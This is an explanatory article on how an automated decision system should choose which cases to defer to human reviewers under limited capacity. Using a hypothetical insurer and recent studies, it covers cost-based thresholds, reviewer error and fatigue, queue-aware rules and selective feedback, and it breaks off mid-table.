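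Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. The insurer could let its reviewers decide a few ordinary claims whenever the queue is empty, without showing them the system's answer. This would not delay any customer, because the system would already have settled these claims.

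### What a deferral screen should show

The experiments support some choices of design better than others.

| Choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Announce that the system has abstained | Accuracy rose by 3.5 points in the test by Bondi and colleagues | Moderate for cases with a single question, unclear for others |
| Hide a tentative answer that is often wrong | Wrong answers misled people in the tests by Bondi, Jabbour, Dratsch and their colleagues | Strong that wrong answers mislead, weaker that hiding is best when most answers are right |
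| Avoid a blank beside visible answers | Jabbour and colleagues found more missed treatments | Weak, because nobody compared it with withholding every answer |
| Warn that deferred cases may be mostly of one kind | *Too Much of the Same* proposes this | Untested |

For a claim with several questions, the safest layout probably hides all the system's answers until the reviewer has decided each question. If some answers have to stay visible, the screen could list the open questions first and require a decision on each. A one-time explanation is not enough, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had correctly answered a question about what a deferral meant. Dratsch's suggestions, reported by RSNA, include showing the probability of each answer, teaching users how the system reaches its answers and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none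 of these.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the machine's output. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a layout that could be used for this. Participants made a choice, saw either advice or the words "No advice available", and then returned to the question with their own choice already filled in. The best evidence for showing advice selectively comes from an experiment by Noti and Chen, summarised in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026). People estimated a defendant's pre-trial risk, and a program showed them an algorithm's score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than their own estimate. They made better predictions than people who always saw the score.

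Another approach never shows the reviewer the machine's answer. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI system judge a case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. For a yes-or-no question, if the machine is right with probability m, each person is right with probability q, and their errors are independent,

accuracy = qm + q(1 − m)q + (1 − q)mq

With q at 0.9 and m at 0.75, this gives 94.5 percent, compared with 90 percent for one reviewer alone. A reviewer who saw the machine's answer could match this by accepting nine in ten suggestions that corrected a mistake and rejecting nine in ten that would have introduced one. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment rejected a much smaller share of wrong suggestions. Showing the machine's answer can still work better when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, but the machine is usually least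 accurate on the cases it defers.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because people and machines tend to err on the same cases, as they did with the wildlife photographs. The second opinions also take time. At these rates, the first reviewer and the system would disagree on 30 percent of deferred claims, which would add 12 reviews to the insurer's usual 40 an hour. The total of 52 is more than the 50 its five reviewers can complete.

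## Choosing the abstention threshold for a given review capacity

The insurer set its threshold to send 4 percent of claims to reviewers. It could do better by working out which claims are worth reviewing, given the cost of a mistake, the cost of a review, the reviewers' error rate and the number of claims they have time for.

The table describes a hypothetical hour after the claims have become harder. It groups the 1,000 claims by the chance that the system's answer is wrong.

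| Chance that the system is wrong | Claims per hour | Expected errors if the system decides them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 |
| 4% | 120 | 4.8 |
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 |

If the system decided every claim, it would make 24.8 mistakes an hour, at a cost of 2,480 units. It would make 16 of these mistakes on the 80 riskiest claims, an error rate of one in five, compared with one in four in the earlier examples.

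### Chow's rule

Let p be the chance that the system is wrong about a claim, L the cost of a wrong decision and ε the cost of a review. If the system decides the claim, the expected cost is pL. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes decides it, the cost is ε. Review is therefore cheaper when pL > ε, or

p > ε / L

This is Chow's rule. For the insurer, ε/L is 5/100, so a claim merits review if the system has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The 80 claims in the top three groups qualify. The 120 claims at 4 percent do not, even though they contain more errors than the 20 claims at 20 percent. Finding one error among those 120 claims would take an average of 25 reviews, which would cost 125 units and save 100.

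Operators often set a target coverage or a maximum selective risk instead of assigning a cost to each review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which sends the cases with the highest expected loss to reviewers. The approaches differ only in where they put the cut-off. If many cases are tied at the cut-off, the system may have to send a random selection of them to meet its target exactly.

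Chow considered a cap on the abstention rate in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), but later research has mostly assumed a fixed cost per abstention. A cap is useful when the cost of an abstention is unknown and the constraint is how fast people can handle the cases.

Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities. If a confidence score of 0.95 means a 5 percent chance of error, the insurer can set τ at 0.95. After a distribution shift, the system might be wrong on 10 percent of claims with that score. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

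Separate thresholds also help when some mistakes are worse than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a system that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as having to do three. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of cool water then merits review if its chance of being wrong is above 1 percent, and a prediction of warm water only if that chance is above 33 percent.

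The same study suggests that, before adding reviews, it may help to make the system choose the safer answer when in doubt. This takes no reviewer time and accounted for most of the reduction in loss. Without any review, the system's mistakes caused a daily loss equivalent to about 2.6 reviews. Making the system more willing to predict warm water, the safer answer, cut that to 0.596, still without reviewers. Chow's rule cut it further, to 0.416, but sent 31 percent of days to a reviewer who was assumed to be perfect.

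### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers are right with probability q, a review costs ε and still leaves a 1 − q chance of a wrong decision. Its expected cost is ε + (1 − q)L, and it is worthwhile when

p > ε / L + (1 − q)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If the insurer's reviewers are wrong on 3 percent of claims, the break-even chance of error is 5 + 3 = 8 percent, and τ falls from 0.95 to 0.92. The same 80 claims still qualify for review. With a 6 percent reviewer error rate, the break-even would be 11 percent, and the 40 claims with a 10 percent chance of error would no longer qualify.

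The next table shows what happens as the insurer sends more claims to review, starting with the riskiest. For now, we assume that there are always enough reviewers and that they are wrong 3 percent of the time.

| Claims reviewed per hour | Wrong decisions, by system or reviewers | Total cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8 | 2,480 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 1,840 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 11.2 | 1,520 |
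| 200 | 10.0 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 8,000 |

The cheapest choice is to review 80 claims. Reviewing 200 prevents slightly more errors, but the extra reviews cost far more than they save. Reviewing everything produces more wrong decisions than reviewing nothing, because people would be wrong on 3 percent of the 800 easy claims, compared with only 0.5 percent for the system.

Yu and colleagues measured a similar effect with simulated reviewers. Without review, their system was right on 92.7 percent of 1,208 test days. A cost-based rule then referred 44 percent of the days to a reviewer. A reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, while one who was right 95 percent of the time raised it to 93.6 percent. To break even, a reviewer had to match the system's own accuracy on the referred days, which was 93.05 percent.

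The system was slightly more accurate on the deferred days than on all days together. The rule had selected many days because a mistake, though unlikely, would be serious. A reviewer has to be very accurate to improve on the system on such days.

Yu and colleagues also tested a reviewer who was right only 70 percent of the time. When the rule accounted for these errors, it abstained on fewer days, and the loss fell from the equivalent of 1.994 reviews a day to 1.563. This was still more than twice the loss of the cautious system with no reviewer.

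A single error rate for reviewers can be misleading. Lonkar recommends measuring separately how often reviewers accept the system's errors and how often they change its correct answers. Suppose reviewers accept 10 percent of its errors and wrongly change 1 percent of its correct answers. They would be wrong on 4.6 percent of claims in the riskiest group but only 1.9 percent of claims where the system has a 10 percent chance of error.

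The rate can also change with the threshold, because a different threshold produces a different mix of cases. *Too Much of the Same* found that the mix affected people's accuracy, so the insurer should measure its reviewers on claims like those the new threshold would send them.

Some reviews can also cost more than they save even when the average review is worthwhile. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) calculated a break-even price of review for each of 15 datasets by dividing the error costs that deferral avoids by the share of cases deferred. For the insurer's 80 claims, the result is 17 units per review, so deferring all 80 would appear worthwhile if each review cost 10 units. But the insurer would lose 3 units on each of the 40 claims at 10 percent, because reviewing one avoids only 7 units of error cost.

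### The shadow price of a review

The five reviewers can complete 50 reviews an hour. Waits grow quickly as utilisation approaches 100 percent, so the insurer plans for 80 percent, or 40 reviews an hour. Twice that many claims merit review each hour.

To choose among them, the insurer can calculate how much each review would save:

value of a review = pL − ε − (1 − q)L

With the insurer's figures this is 100p − 8, where p is a fraction.

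| Chance that the system is wrong | Value of reviewing one claim | Claims | Reviewed with 40 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 4% | −4 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −7.5 | 800 | 0 |

The top two groups fill all 40 slots. One more slot would go to a claim at 10 percent and save 2 units, so the shadow price of review is 2 units. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) uses the same idea to decide which queries should go to a slower and more expensive AI model, and describes the shadow price as a penalty for using one more unit of a limited budget.

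If λ is the shadow price, a review is worthwhile only if its value exceeds λ. Rearranging gives

p > (ε + λ) / L + (1 − q)

An operator can find λ by starting at zero and raising it until the claims still sent to review fit the available slots. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) derives a general rule of this kind for choosing cases under a budget. For the insurer, λ = 2 gives a break-even of 7 + 3 = 10 percent, so τ falls from 0.92 to 0.90. The system abstains only on scores below τ, so it now decides the claims at 10 percent itself.

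The shadow price indicates whether another reviewer would be worth hiring. At the planned utilisation, a sixth reviewer would add eight slots an hour, together worth 16 units beyond the ordinary cost of the reviews. Losing a reviewer would have a much larger effect, because the insurer would have to drop eight claims an hour at 20 percent, each worth 12 units, and would lose 96 units an hour.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the cost of delay to other tasks, θ, plays a similar role to the shadow price. It rises gradually as the queue lengthens, whereas a fixed limit of 40 reviews has no effect until the 41st claim arrives. The shadow price of 2 units therefore applies to this hour, and is zero in an ordinary hour with spare slots.

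A limit on reviews can conflict with a limit on risk. With 40 claims under review, the system decides the other 960 and gets 12.8 of them wrong, a selective risk of 1.3 percent. To bring this below 1 percent, the insurer would have to send at least 76 claims to reviewers, far more than the team can complete, so no threshold meets both limits. Lonkar concludes that in this case the system does not qualify for automatic processing under the operator's own policy, and that the operator must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

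Risk limits can require a very large number of reviews. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether an AI model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The tool had to abstain on 51 percent of cases to maintain its guarantee on errors.

### Reviewing fewer cases carefully

A manager might prefer the team to review all 80 claims quickly. Suppose this raises the reviewers' error rate from 3 to 12 percent.

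| | Review 40 carefully | Rush all 80 |
|---|---|---|
| System errors removed | 12 | 16 |
| Reviewer errors added | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Net reduction in errors | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 14.0 | 18.4 |

Rushing removes four more of the system's errors but adds 8.4 reviewer errors. On the 40 claims where the system has a 10 percent error rate, hurried reviewers are less accurate than the system. They also make more mistakes than unhurried reviewers on the riskiest claims, where careful review helps most.

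The comparison depends on the assumed 12 percent. Rushing would prevent more errors than careful review if the reviewers' error rate stayed below 6.5 percent. That is possible for some tasks, since the English mammography experts sped up during their sessions without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, although they chose their own pace.

When accuracy falls with load, each additional review also affects the others. Let n be the number of reviews an hour, h the reviewers' error rate at that load, and h′ the amount by which one more review raises it. An additional review is worthwhile only if

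p > ε / L + h + n × h′

The last term is the harm to the claims already under review. If the error rate rises steadily from 3 percent at 40 reviews to 12 percent at 80, each extra review raises it by 0.225 percentage points. Across the 40 claims already under review, that adds 0.09 errors on average. Reviewing the 41st claim would therefore be justified only if its chance of being wrong were more than 17 percent (5 + 3 + 9).

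The system has a 10 percent chance of being wrong on the next available claim. Reviewing that claim would remove an average of 0.1 system errors and add about 0.12 reviewer errors, so it would increase total errors even if the review took no time or money. The net reduction in errors falls from 10.8 with 40 reviews to 9.5 with 60 and 6.4 with 80.

The best number of reviews depends on how quickly reviewers' accuracy falls, which few organisations have measured. Zhang and colleagues used simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as cases accumulate. If real reviewers' accuracy changes in the same way, a threshold based on their accuracy early in a shift will send them too many claims later.

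### Cases where review helps most

So far, the insurer has ranked claims by the chance that the system is wrong. This works if every claim takes equally long to review and reviewers can correct every kind of error equally well. Several papers from 2026 examine what happens when these conditions fail.

Suppose a claim with a 40 percent chance of error takes 15 minutes to review, while claims with a 20 percent chance take six minutes each. If the cost of a review is proportional to its length, the long review costs 12.5 units and has a value of 24.5. In the same 15 minutes, a reviewer could complete two and a half of the shorter reviews, worth 30 units, so the less risky claims should go first.

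Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also consider whether a reviewer can correct the error. They score each case as

review value = risk × ease of correction × severity ÷ review cost

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which were wrong, with enough capacity to review 20 percent. Ranking by risk left 60.5 percent of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0 percent. But the risk ranking left 88.1 percent of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 71.6 percent for the value ranking. The risk ranking selected about 43 errors that could be corrected using the available evidence, and the value ranking selected about 102.

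A reviewer can easily correct a wrong figure if the right one is in a table, but an overstated conclusion may have no single correct replacement. The value ranking therefore ranked numerical errors higher, and in one detailed breakdown it left every such conclusion unreviewed. It also left more of the severe errors uncorrected. With this ranking, the insurer could correct many small payment amounts but miss a few large frauds.

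Park and colleagues used fixed rules to determine which errors were correctable, and no people took part. They also gave no credit for withholding a doubtful answer, even though an insurance reviewer who cannot establish the correct payment can still stop a wrong one.

A review also has little value if its result would not change what happens next. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30 percent chance of having a disease, and a radiologist's opinion would raise this to 70 percent. The opinion changes the decision if doctors treat anyone whose chance is above 50 percent, but not if treatment is so harmful that they require 83 percent.

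Shah, Mandal and Azhar tested this in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026), using 500 chest X-rays, an AI model and readings by five radiologists. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. When false alarms and missed disease were weighted equally, the X-rays on which a radiologist's reading added the most information also tended to be those on which it had the most estimated value for the decision. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as missed disease, radiologists' readings rarely changed the best decision. On average, a radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision on 97.4 percent of the X-rays where the radiologist disagreed most strongly with the model.

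They then compared ways of choosing 10 percent of the X-rays for review. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, random selection raised the share of correct decisions by 3.9 percentage points. Choosing the X-rays on which the model was closest to changing its decision raised it by 7.4 points, and choosing them by predicting how a radiologist's reading would change the decision raised it by 8.8 points. When false alarms counted as the worse mistake, no method helped much.

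The advantage of the more complex method was therefore modest and depended on good estimates of how radiologists would respond. The study also reused existing readings, so it did not test how radiologists would behave in a working review queue. An insurer could start with a simpler measure, removing claims from the queue that it would pay regardless of what the reviewer found.

None of these rankings can reveal confident errors if the risk estimates are wrong. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) studied this problem in software that detects network attacks. Reviewers who start with the least certain cases may never reach an unfamiliar attack that the software confidently classifies as harmless.

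The method adds a second list of cases whose predictions form unusual patterns with those of neighbouring devices. Reviewers check pairs of cases, one from each list. If the new list appears to contain more errors, its remaining cases replace some of those on the original list. The total number of reviews, including those used for the comparison, stays at 10 percent of all cases. The comparison took about 5 percent of these reviews. In all four main tests, the method corrected more errors on average than reviewing the least certain cases first.

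The insurer could do something similar by giving a few of its 40 slots to claims that score above the threshold, to learn whether the system's confident answers were still reliable. Each of these slots would sacrifice up to 12 units of value, the amount lost by dropping a claim at 20 percent.

### Limits for each day and each reviewer

A limit on reviews has to apply over a period, and a threshold that satisfies a monthly limit can still overload reviewers on some days. Suppose that the insurer's team works 20 eight-hour days a month and can complete 8,000 reviews. On 18 days, 40 claims an hour need review, and on the other two days, 80 do. The monthly total is 7,040, or 88 percent of capacity, so the threshold appears to leave room to spare. On each of the two busy days, however, 640 claims arrive and the team can complete only 400.

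In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) divide cases into batches, such as one day's work, and limit how many cases each reviewer receives per batch. The right batch length depends on how long a case can wait. An insurer that promises answers within a day can use daily limits, but a driverless-car company whose vehicles wait in traffic needs per-minute limits.

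Limits for the whole team can also hide overload. If 40 storm claims arrive in an hour and only two of the five reviewers know how to assess them, the team's utilisation is 0.8, but the two specialists can complete only 20 of the claims in that hour, so their utilisation is 2.

Alves and colleagues' method estimates how likely the system and each reviewer are to decide each case correctly. It then searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the most expected correct decisions, or the lowest expected loss, without exceeding anyone's capacity. Assigning cases one at a time can give a worse result.

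Suppose a senior reviewer with one free slot is right on 95 percent of storm claims and 94 percent of theft claims, while a junior colleague is right on 70 percent of storm claims and 92 percent of theft claims. If a theft claim arrives first and goes to the senior reviewer, the junior reviewer gets the storm claim that follows, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.64. If the senior reviewer takes the storm claim and the junior reviewer takes the theft claim, the expected number is 1.87.

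Alves and colleagues tested the method on synthetic bank-account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4 percent, although in one of the six scenarios it was not clearly better than assigning cases at random. The researchers acknowledge that if the best analysts get the hardest cases, their measured performance falls, and managers may judge them unfairly. Giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases would allow a fair comparison.

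In this method, the operator enters the limits when cases arrive, so they can reflect holidays and sick leave without retraining. Some other methods train the system and the deferral rule together, which can leave the system poorly trained on the cases it is likely to defer. Alves and colleagues warn that such a system is vulnerable when reviewers are unavailable, because it must then decide the cases it handles worst.

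### Setting and testing the threshold

An operator can combine these steps into a procedure.

1. Measure the inputs. Group recent cases with known answers by confidence score and count how often the system was wrong in each group. Record how long reviews take and how often reviewers are wrong, both at their normal pace and when they hurry. Lonkar also recommends recording how often reviewers agree with one another and how many cases they cannot resolve.

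2. Set the headroom. At a planned utilisation of 80 percent, the workload can grow by 25 percent before the queue saturates. At 50 percent, it can double. Apply the limit to the longest period a case can safely wait, and to each group of reviewers who can handle a particular kind of case.

3. Choose the threshold. Calculate the value of a review for each group of cases, fill the available slots from the top and stop when the slots run out or the value reaches zero. Check that the selective risk on the remaining cases is acceptable. Use one set of past cases to choose the threshold and another to test it.

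4. Test the threshold against a doubled abstention rate. A fall of 0.35 standard deviations in average confidence was enough to double the insurer's rate, so this is a realistic test. Calculate the backlog if all the extra cases go to reviewers, and the cost of the additional errors if they do not.

If the insurer's system passed all 80 claims to reviewers, the backlog would grow by 30 claims an hour. Reviewing only the 40 most valuable claims would cost 80 units an hour more than reviewing all 80 carefully, but carefully reviewing all 80 at the planned utilisation would take five more reviewers. If hours this busy made up a tenth of the year, keeping those reviewers on standby would be worth an average of 8 units an hour, less than the cost of two reviews. If the system had a 20 percent chance of being wrong on each of the extra 40 claims, the same reviewers would be worth 48 units an hour.

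## Thresholds that respond to the backlog and to reviewer fatigue

The insurer chose its threshold for a planned load of 40 reviews an hour. If it keeps that threshold all day, the system sends a given doubtful claim to reviewers whether the queue is empty or 200 claims long, and whether the reviewers have just arrived or have worked for seven hours. Some newer rules adjust the threshold as the queue grows or the reviewers tire.

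### Counting the claims already waiting

Saketos and colleagues derived the best rule for a simple queue. Their model divides time into short rounds, with at most one claim arriving in each. The system either accepts its own answer or defers the claim. It pays for each wrong answer it accepts, for each review and, in every round, for each claim still waiting. The cheapest policy is to defer a claim when

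pL > M(b)

where pL is again the expected cost of letting the system decide, b is the number of claims waiting, and M(b) is the marginal cost of deferral. Under Chow's rule, this cost is always ε, the price of a review. Here it also includes the future cost of making the queue one claim longer.

To find M(b), one normally has to work backwards from the end of the period, because each deferral affects later ones. The last round is simple enough to do by hand, since no more claims will arrive. Suppose that the team finishes a claim in each round with probability s, and that a waiting claim costs H per round. A claim that joins b others leaves the queue after (b + 1)/s rounds on average. The first of these is free, because the model charges only for claims already in the queue when a round begins. The marginal cost is therefore

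M(b) = ε + H × [(b + 1)/s − 1]

With an error cost of 100, a review cost of 5, a holding cost of 0.5 and a service probability of 0.5, this comes to 5.5 + b.

| Claims waiting | Cost of the review | Cost of the added wait | Break-even chance of error | Confidence threshold τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.945 |
| 9 | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5% | 0.855 |
| 29 | 5 | 29.5 | 34.5% | 0.655 |

Each claim in the queue raises the break-even chance of error by one percentage point. The cost of the added wait works like the shadow price, except that it changes with every arrival and every completed review. Claims with a 10 percent chance of error would go to reviewers only while four or fewer others were waiting, and claims with a 40 percent chance only while 34 or fewer were. Fewer claims qualify for review as the queue grows, which limits the backlog.

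In earlier rounds, a deferral can also delay claims that have yet to arrive. Saketos and colleagues prove that the break-even chance is never below its value in the last round with an empty queue, which is 5.5 percent here. They also prove that within any round, it never falls as the queue grows.

They tested the rule on language models answering questions in mathematics and medicine, with a simulated queue that could hold eight questions. A question arrived in every round, and the experts finished a review in 35 percent of rounds. With the test's costs, the formula gives a last-round break-even of 31 percent with an empty queue and 91 percent with seven questions waiting. When the queue is full, the system has to accept its own answer, however doubtful. Rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse, except when experts answered each question before the next one arrived.

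### Which posts to review on a social network

In 2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for some 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents a rule for platforms like this. The software immediately keeps or removes each post and may also send it to reviewers, who can reverse the decision. The software's decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post, whereas a deferred claim remains undecided while it waits.

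The software sends a post for review when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected harm per period if the software's decision stands, ℓ is the number of periods for which people will view the post, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets the balance between mistakes and delay. A mistake can be a harmful post left up or a harmless one taken down.

A second rule determines which post reviewers take next. For each type of post, the software multiplies the number waiting by how fast reviewers can handle that type. Reviewers then take the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

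Lykouris and Weng compare the queue-aware rule with an idealised benchmark that has the same review capacity but very little delay. A fixed threshold can do badly against this benchmark, because reviewers get either nothing or everything if all the posts fall on one side of it. Its excess loss can grow in proportion to ℓ, the time posts stay in view, whereas the excess loss under the queue-aware rule grows at most in proportion to the square root of the longest such time. If posts stayed in view 100 times as long, the excess loss could grow a hundredfold under the fixed threshold but only about tenfold under the queue-aware rule. The queue-aware rule's guarantee holds even if the numbers of posts and reviewers change over time.

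One simulation alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two reviewers for 1,000 periods. The software's decisions were right for about 84 percent of the easy posts and 54 percent of the difficult ones. With the standard setting of β and posts that stay in view for 500 periods, the rule admits a difficult post when five or fewer difficult posts are waiting, and an easy post when at most one easy post is waiting.

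The rule's excess loss stayed close to zero at every post lifetime tested. The alternatives were to review nothing, everything or only one type of post, or to match admissions to the number of reviewers on duty. Their excess losses were much higher and generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. The last alternative did badly even though it adjusted to the staffing in every period. It sent reviewers as much work as they could complete on average, a utilisation of 1, and did not adjust for the backlog that random variation then produced.

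### Accepted answers that nobody checks

The insurer rarely knows in advance how reliable its system is at each level of confidence. It can learn this from the reviewers' decisions, but only for the claims the system defers. When the system accepts its own answer, nobody finds out whether the answer was right. Researchers call this selective feedback.

A few lucky answers can therefore leave a system with a lasting overestimate of its accuracy. Suppose the system is right on 70 percent of claims at some level of confidence. There is a 34 percent chance that reviewers will find its first three answers at that level correct. A system that relied on this record alone would estimate its accuracy at 100 percent and stop deferring such claims, so it would get no further reviews to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues found that a version of their rule with this flaw performed poorly.

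To fix this, they use a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. The table applies their formula, set for 100,000 rounds, to a system that reviewers have found right 95 percent of the time.

| Reviews completed | Answers found correct | Accuracy the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% |
| 20 | 19 | 40% |
| 200 | 190 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90% |

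At first, the rule defers nearly everything and so collects the evidence it needs. After 200 reviews it uses a 17 percent chance of error, which still justifies a review when nine claims are waiting but not when 29 are. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the worst-case extra loss from learning by more than logarithmic factors.

Pessimism ensures that the system defers unfamiliar cases, but reviewers may still never reach them. Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform with text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95 percent of them harmful. The software had no information about the videos and kept them all up by default. It used an optimistic estimate of the value of reviewing them, which favours review just as pessimism about the machine does. But the texts stayed in view ten times as long, so the software queued more of them for review, and reviewers always worked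 on the longer queue. They saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrived during the simulation.

The solution was a separate queue for posts of a type that the software cannot yet confidently classify as harmful or harmless. The queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. With this change, the software soon learned to classify the videos as harmful. Lykouris and Weng prefer this to permanently assigning some reviewers to labelling, which can waste their time when few posts need labels.

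A queue-aware threshold makes selective feedback worse under heavy load. The insurer's reviewers see claims with an estimated 10 percent chance of error when the queue is empty, but not when nine claims are waiting. If a storm had raised the true chance to 30 percent, these claims would be worth reviewing even with nine waiting, but the insurer would have no new reviewers' decisions to learn this from.

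The pessimistic estimate and the reserved place protect against having too few reviews, but not against having old ones. Both papers assume that the reliability they are estimating stays constant. Suppose the system's accuracy at some level of confidence falls from 95 to 80 percent after 1,000 reviews. After reviewers check another 100 claims at that level, the accuracy across all 1,100 reviews is still 93.6 percent. The reserved place stops taking posts of a given type once the software is confident about that type, and nothing makes it start again if those posts later change.

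### Reviewers who tire during a session

Both queue models also assume that reviewers are always right. Allowing for their mistakes changes the condition for deferring a claim to

p > M(b)/L + (1 − q)

If hurried reviewers are wrong 12 percent of the time, the break-even chance with nine claims waiting rises from 14.5 percent to 26.5 percent. Two systems from 2026 try to track changes in the reviewers' error rate during a working session, but neither includes a queue.

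Zhang and colleagues released FALCON in April. It counts the cases, n, that a reviewer has handled so far in the session. In their simulations, the reviewer's accuracy first rises and then falls:

accuracy = A₀ + (A₁ − A₀)(n/n₁)² up to case n₁

accuracy = A₂ + (A₁ − A₂) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂))) after case n₁

A₀ is the starting accuracy, A₁ the peak and A₂ the floor. The decline is steepest around case n₂, and k determines how sudden it is. In one example, the reviewer's accuracy starts at 90 percent, peaks near 100 percent early in the session and eventually falls towards 70 percent.

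FALCON learns by trial and error when to defer, to maximize the number of correct decisions over the whole session. Giving the reviewer an easy case early leaves them less accurate for hard cases that may come later. The operator also sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases the reviewer receives. During training, a penalty on deferring grows when the share is above the upper limit, and another penalty grows when it is below the lower limit.

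Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that treat reviewers as unchanging. The scores below are accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Images | FALCON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Colon tissue | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Collagen fibres | 86.1% | 84.6% |

In further tests on the everyday objects, without retraining for the particular reviewer, FALCON led by about 2.5 points when the reviewer stayed accurate and by more than 4 points when the reviewer tired at a normal or rapid rate.

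These tests favour FALCON, because the simulated reviewers tired along the same kind of curve it had trained on. In the simulations, every case was equally tiring, and reviewers did not recover until the next session. One test used a decline measured in real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms, and FALCON still did best. But the reviewers in that test were also simulated, and the much larger English screening study found no such loss of ability during a session.

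Mou and colleagues' system, EDA-L2D, records whether the reviewer was right on recent deferred cases. It uses this record and patterns learned in training to decide whether to defer the next case, without assuming any particular curve. Mou and colleagues compared it with a standard deferral system that ignored time.

In a test on photographs, the researchers simulated reviewers from the accuracy curves of three real people. EDA-L2D raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers instead replayed 200 actual answers from each person, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. In a test on abusive posts with invented patterns of fatigue and practice, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

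Mou and colleagues also ran tests on chest X-rays. AUROC, which measures how well a system ranks scans with a finding above scans without it, rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for general patients and from 0.774 to 0.806 for emergency patients. They based the pattern of fatigue on a study of radiologists but exaggerated it to make the differences between methods easier to see, so the gains in a real hospital could be much smaller.

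Most of the improvement came from knowing when reviewers usually tire. In the photograph test, withholding all information about a reviewer's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. The information helped more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but it added only 0.58 points for one reviewer during a 15-point drop in accuracy. The insurer might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple timetable that sends reviewers fewer claims late in a shift, provided it has measured how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift.

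Selective feedback affects this approach too, because a system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no evidence that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to that reviewer to check. They also warn that managers could use the records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions.

### Accepting more machine answers during a shift

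These rules generally move cases from people to the machine when reviewers are overloaded or less accurate. This could be the wrong response during a distribution shift. Lower scores send more cases to reviewers, the longer queue raises the break-even chance of error, and the system then accepts answers based on scores that the shift may have made unreliable.

Suppose that 29 claims are waiting during the busy hour described earlier, so the break-even chance is 34.5 percent. The system keeps 20 claims that it rates at a 20 percent chance of error and 40 that it rates at 10 percent, so the insurer expects eight mistakes. If the shift has doubled the true chances, there will be 16, and the extra mistakes will cost 800 units an hour. The first 20 claims would then have a 40 percent chance of error and be worth reviewing even with such a long queue. Meanwhile the backlog stops growing, so a manager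 could easily think that the situation is improving.

In experiments by Saketos and colleagues, the models' confidence on medical questions was a poor indicator of whether they were right. Even when all 20 of a model's attempts at a question agreed, the larger model was correct only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. A queue-aware rule that treated the confidence scores as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version that learned from reviews. That version succeeded partly because the models' accuracy did not change during the test.

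None of the four models allows for a shift that changes how reliable the machine is.

| Model | What changes the threshold | Reviewers | Incoming cases |
|---|---|---|---|
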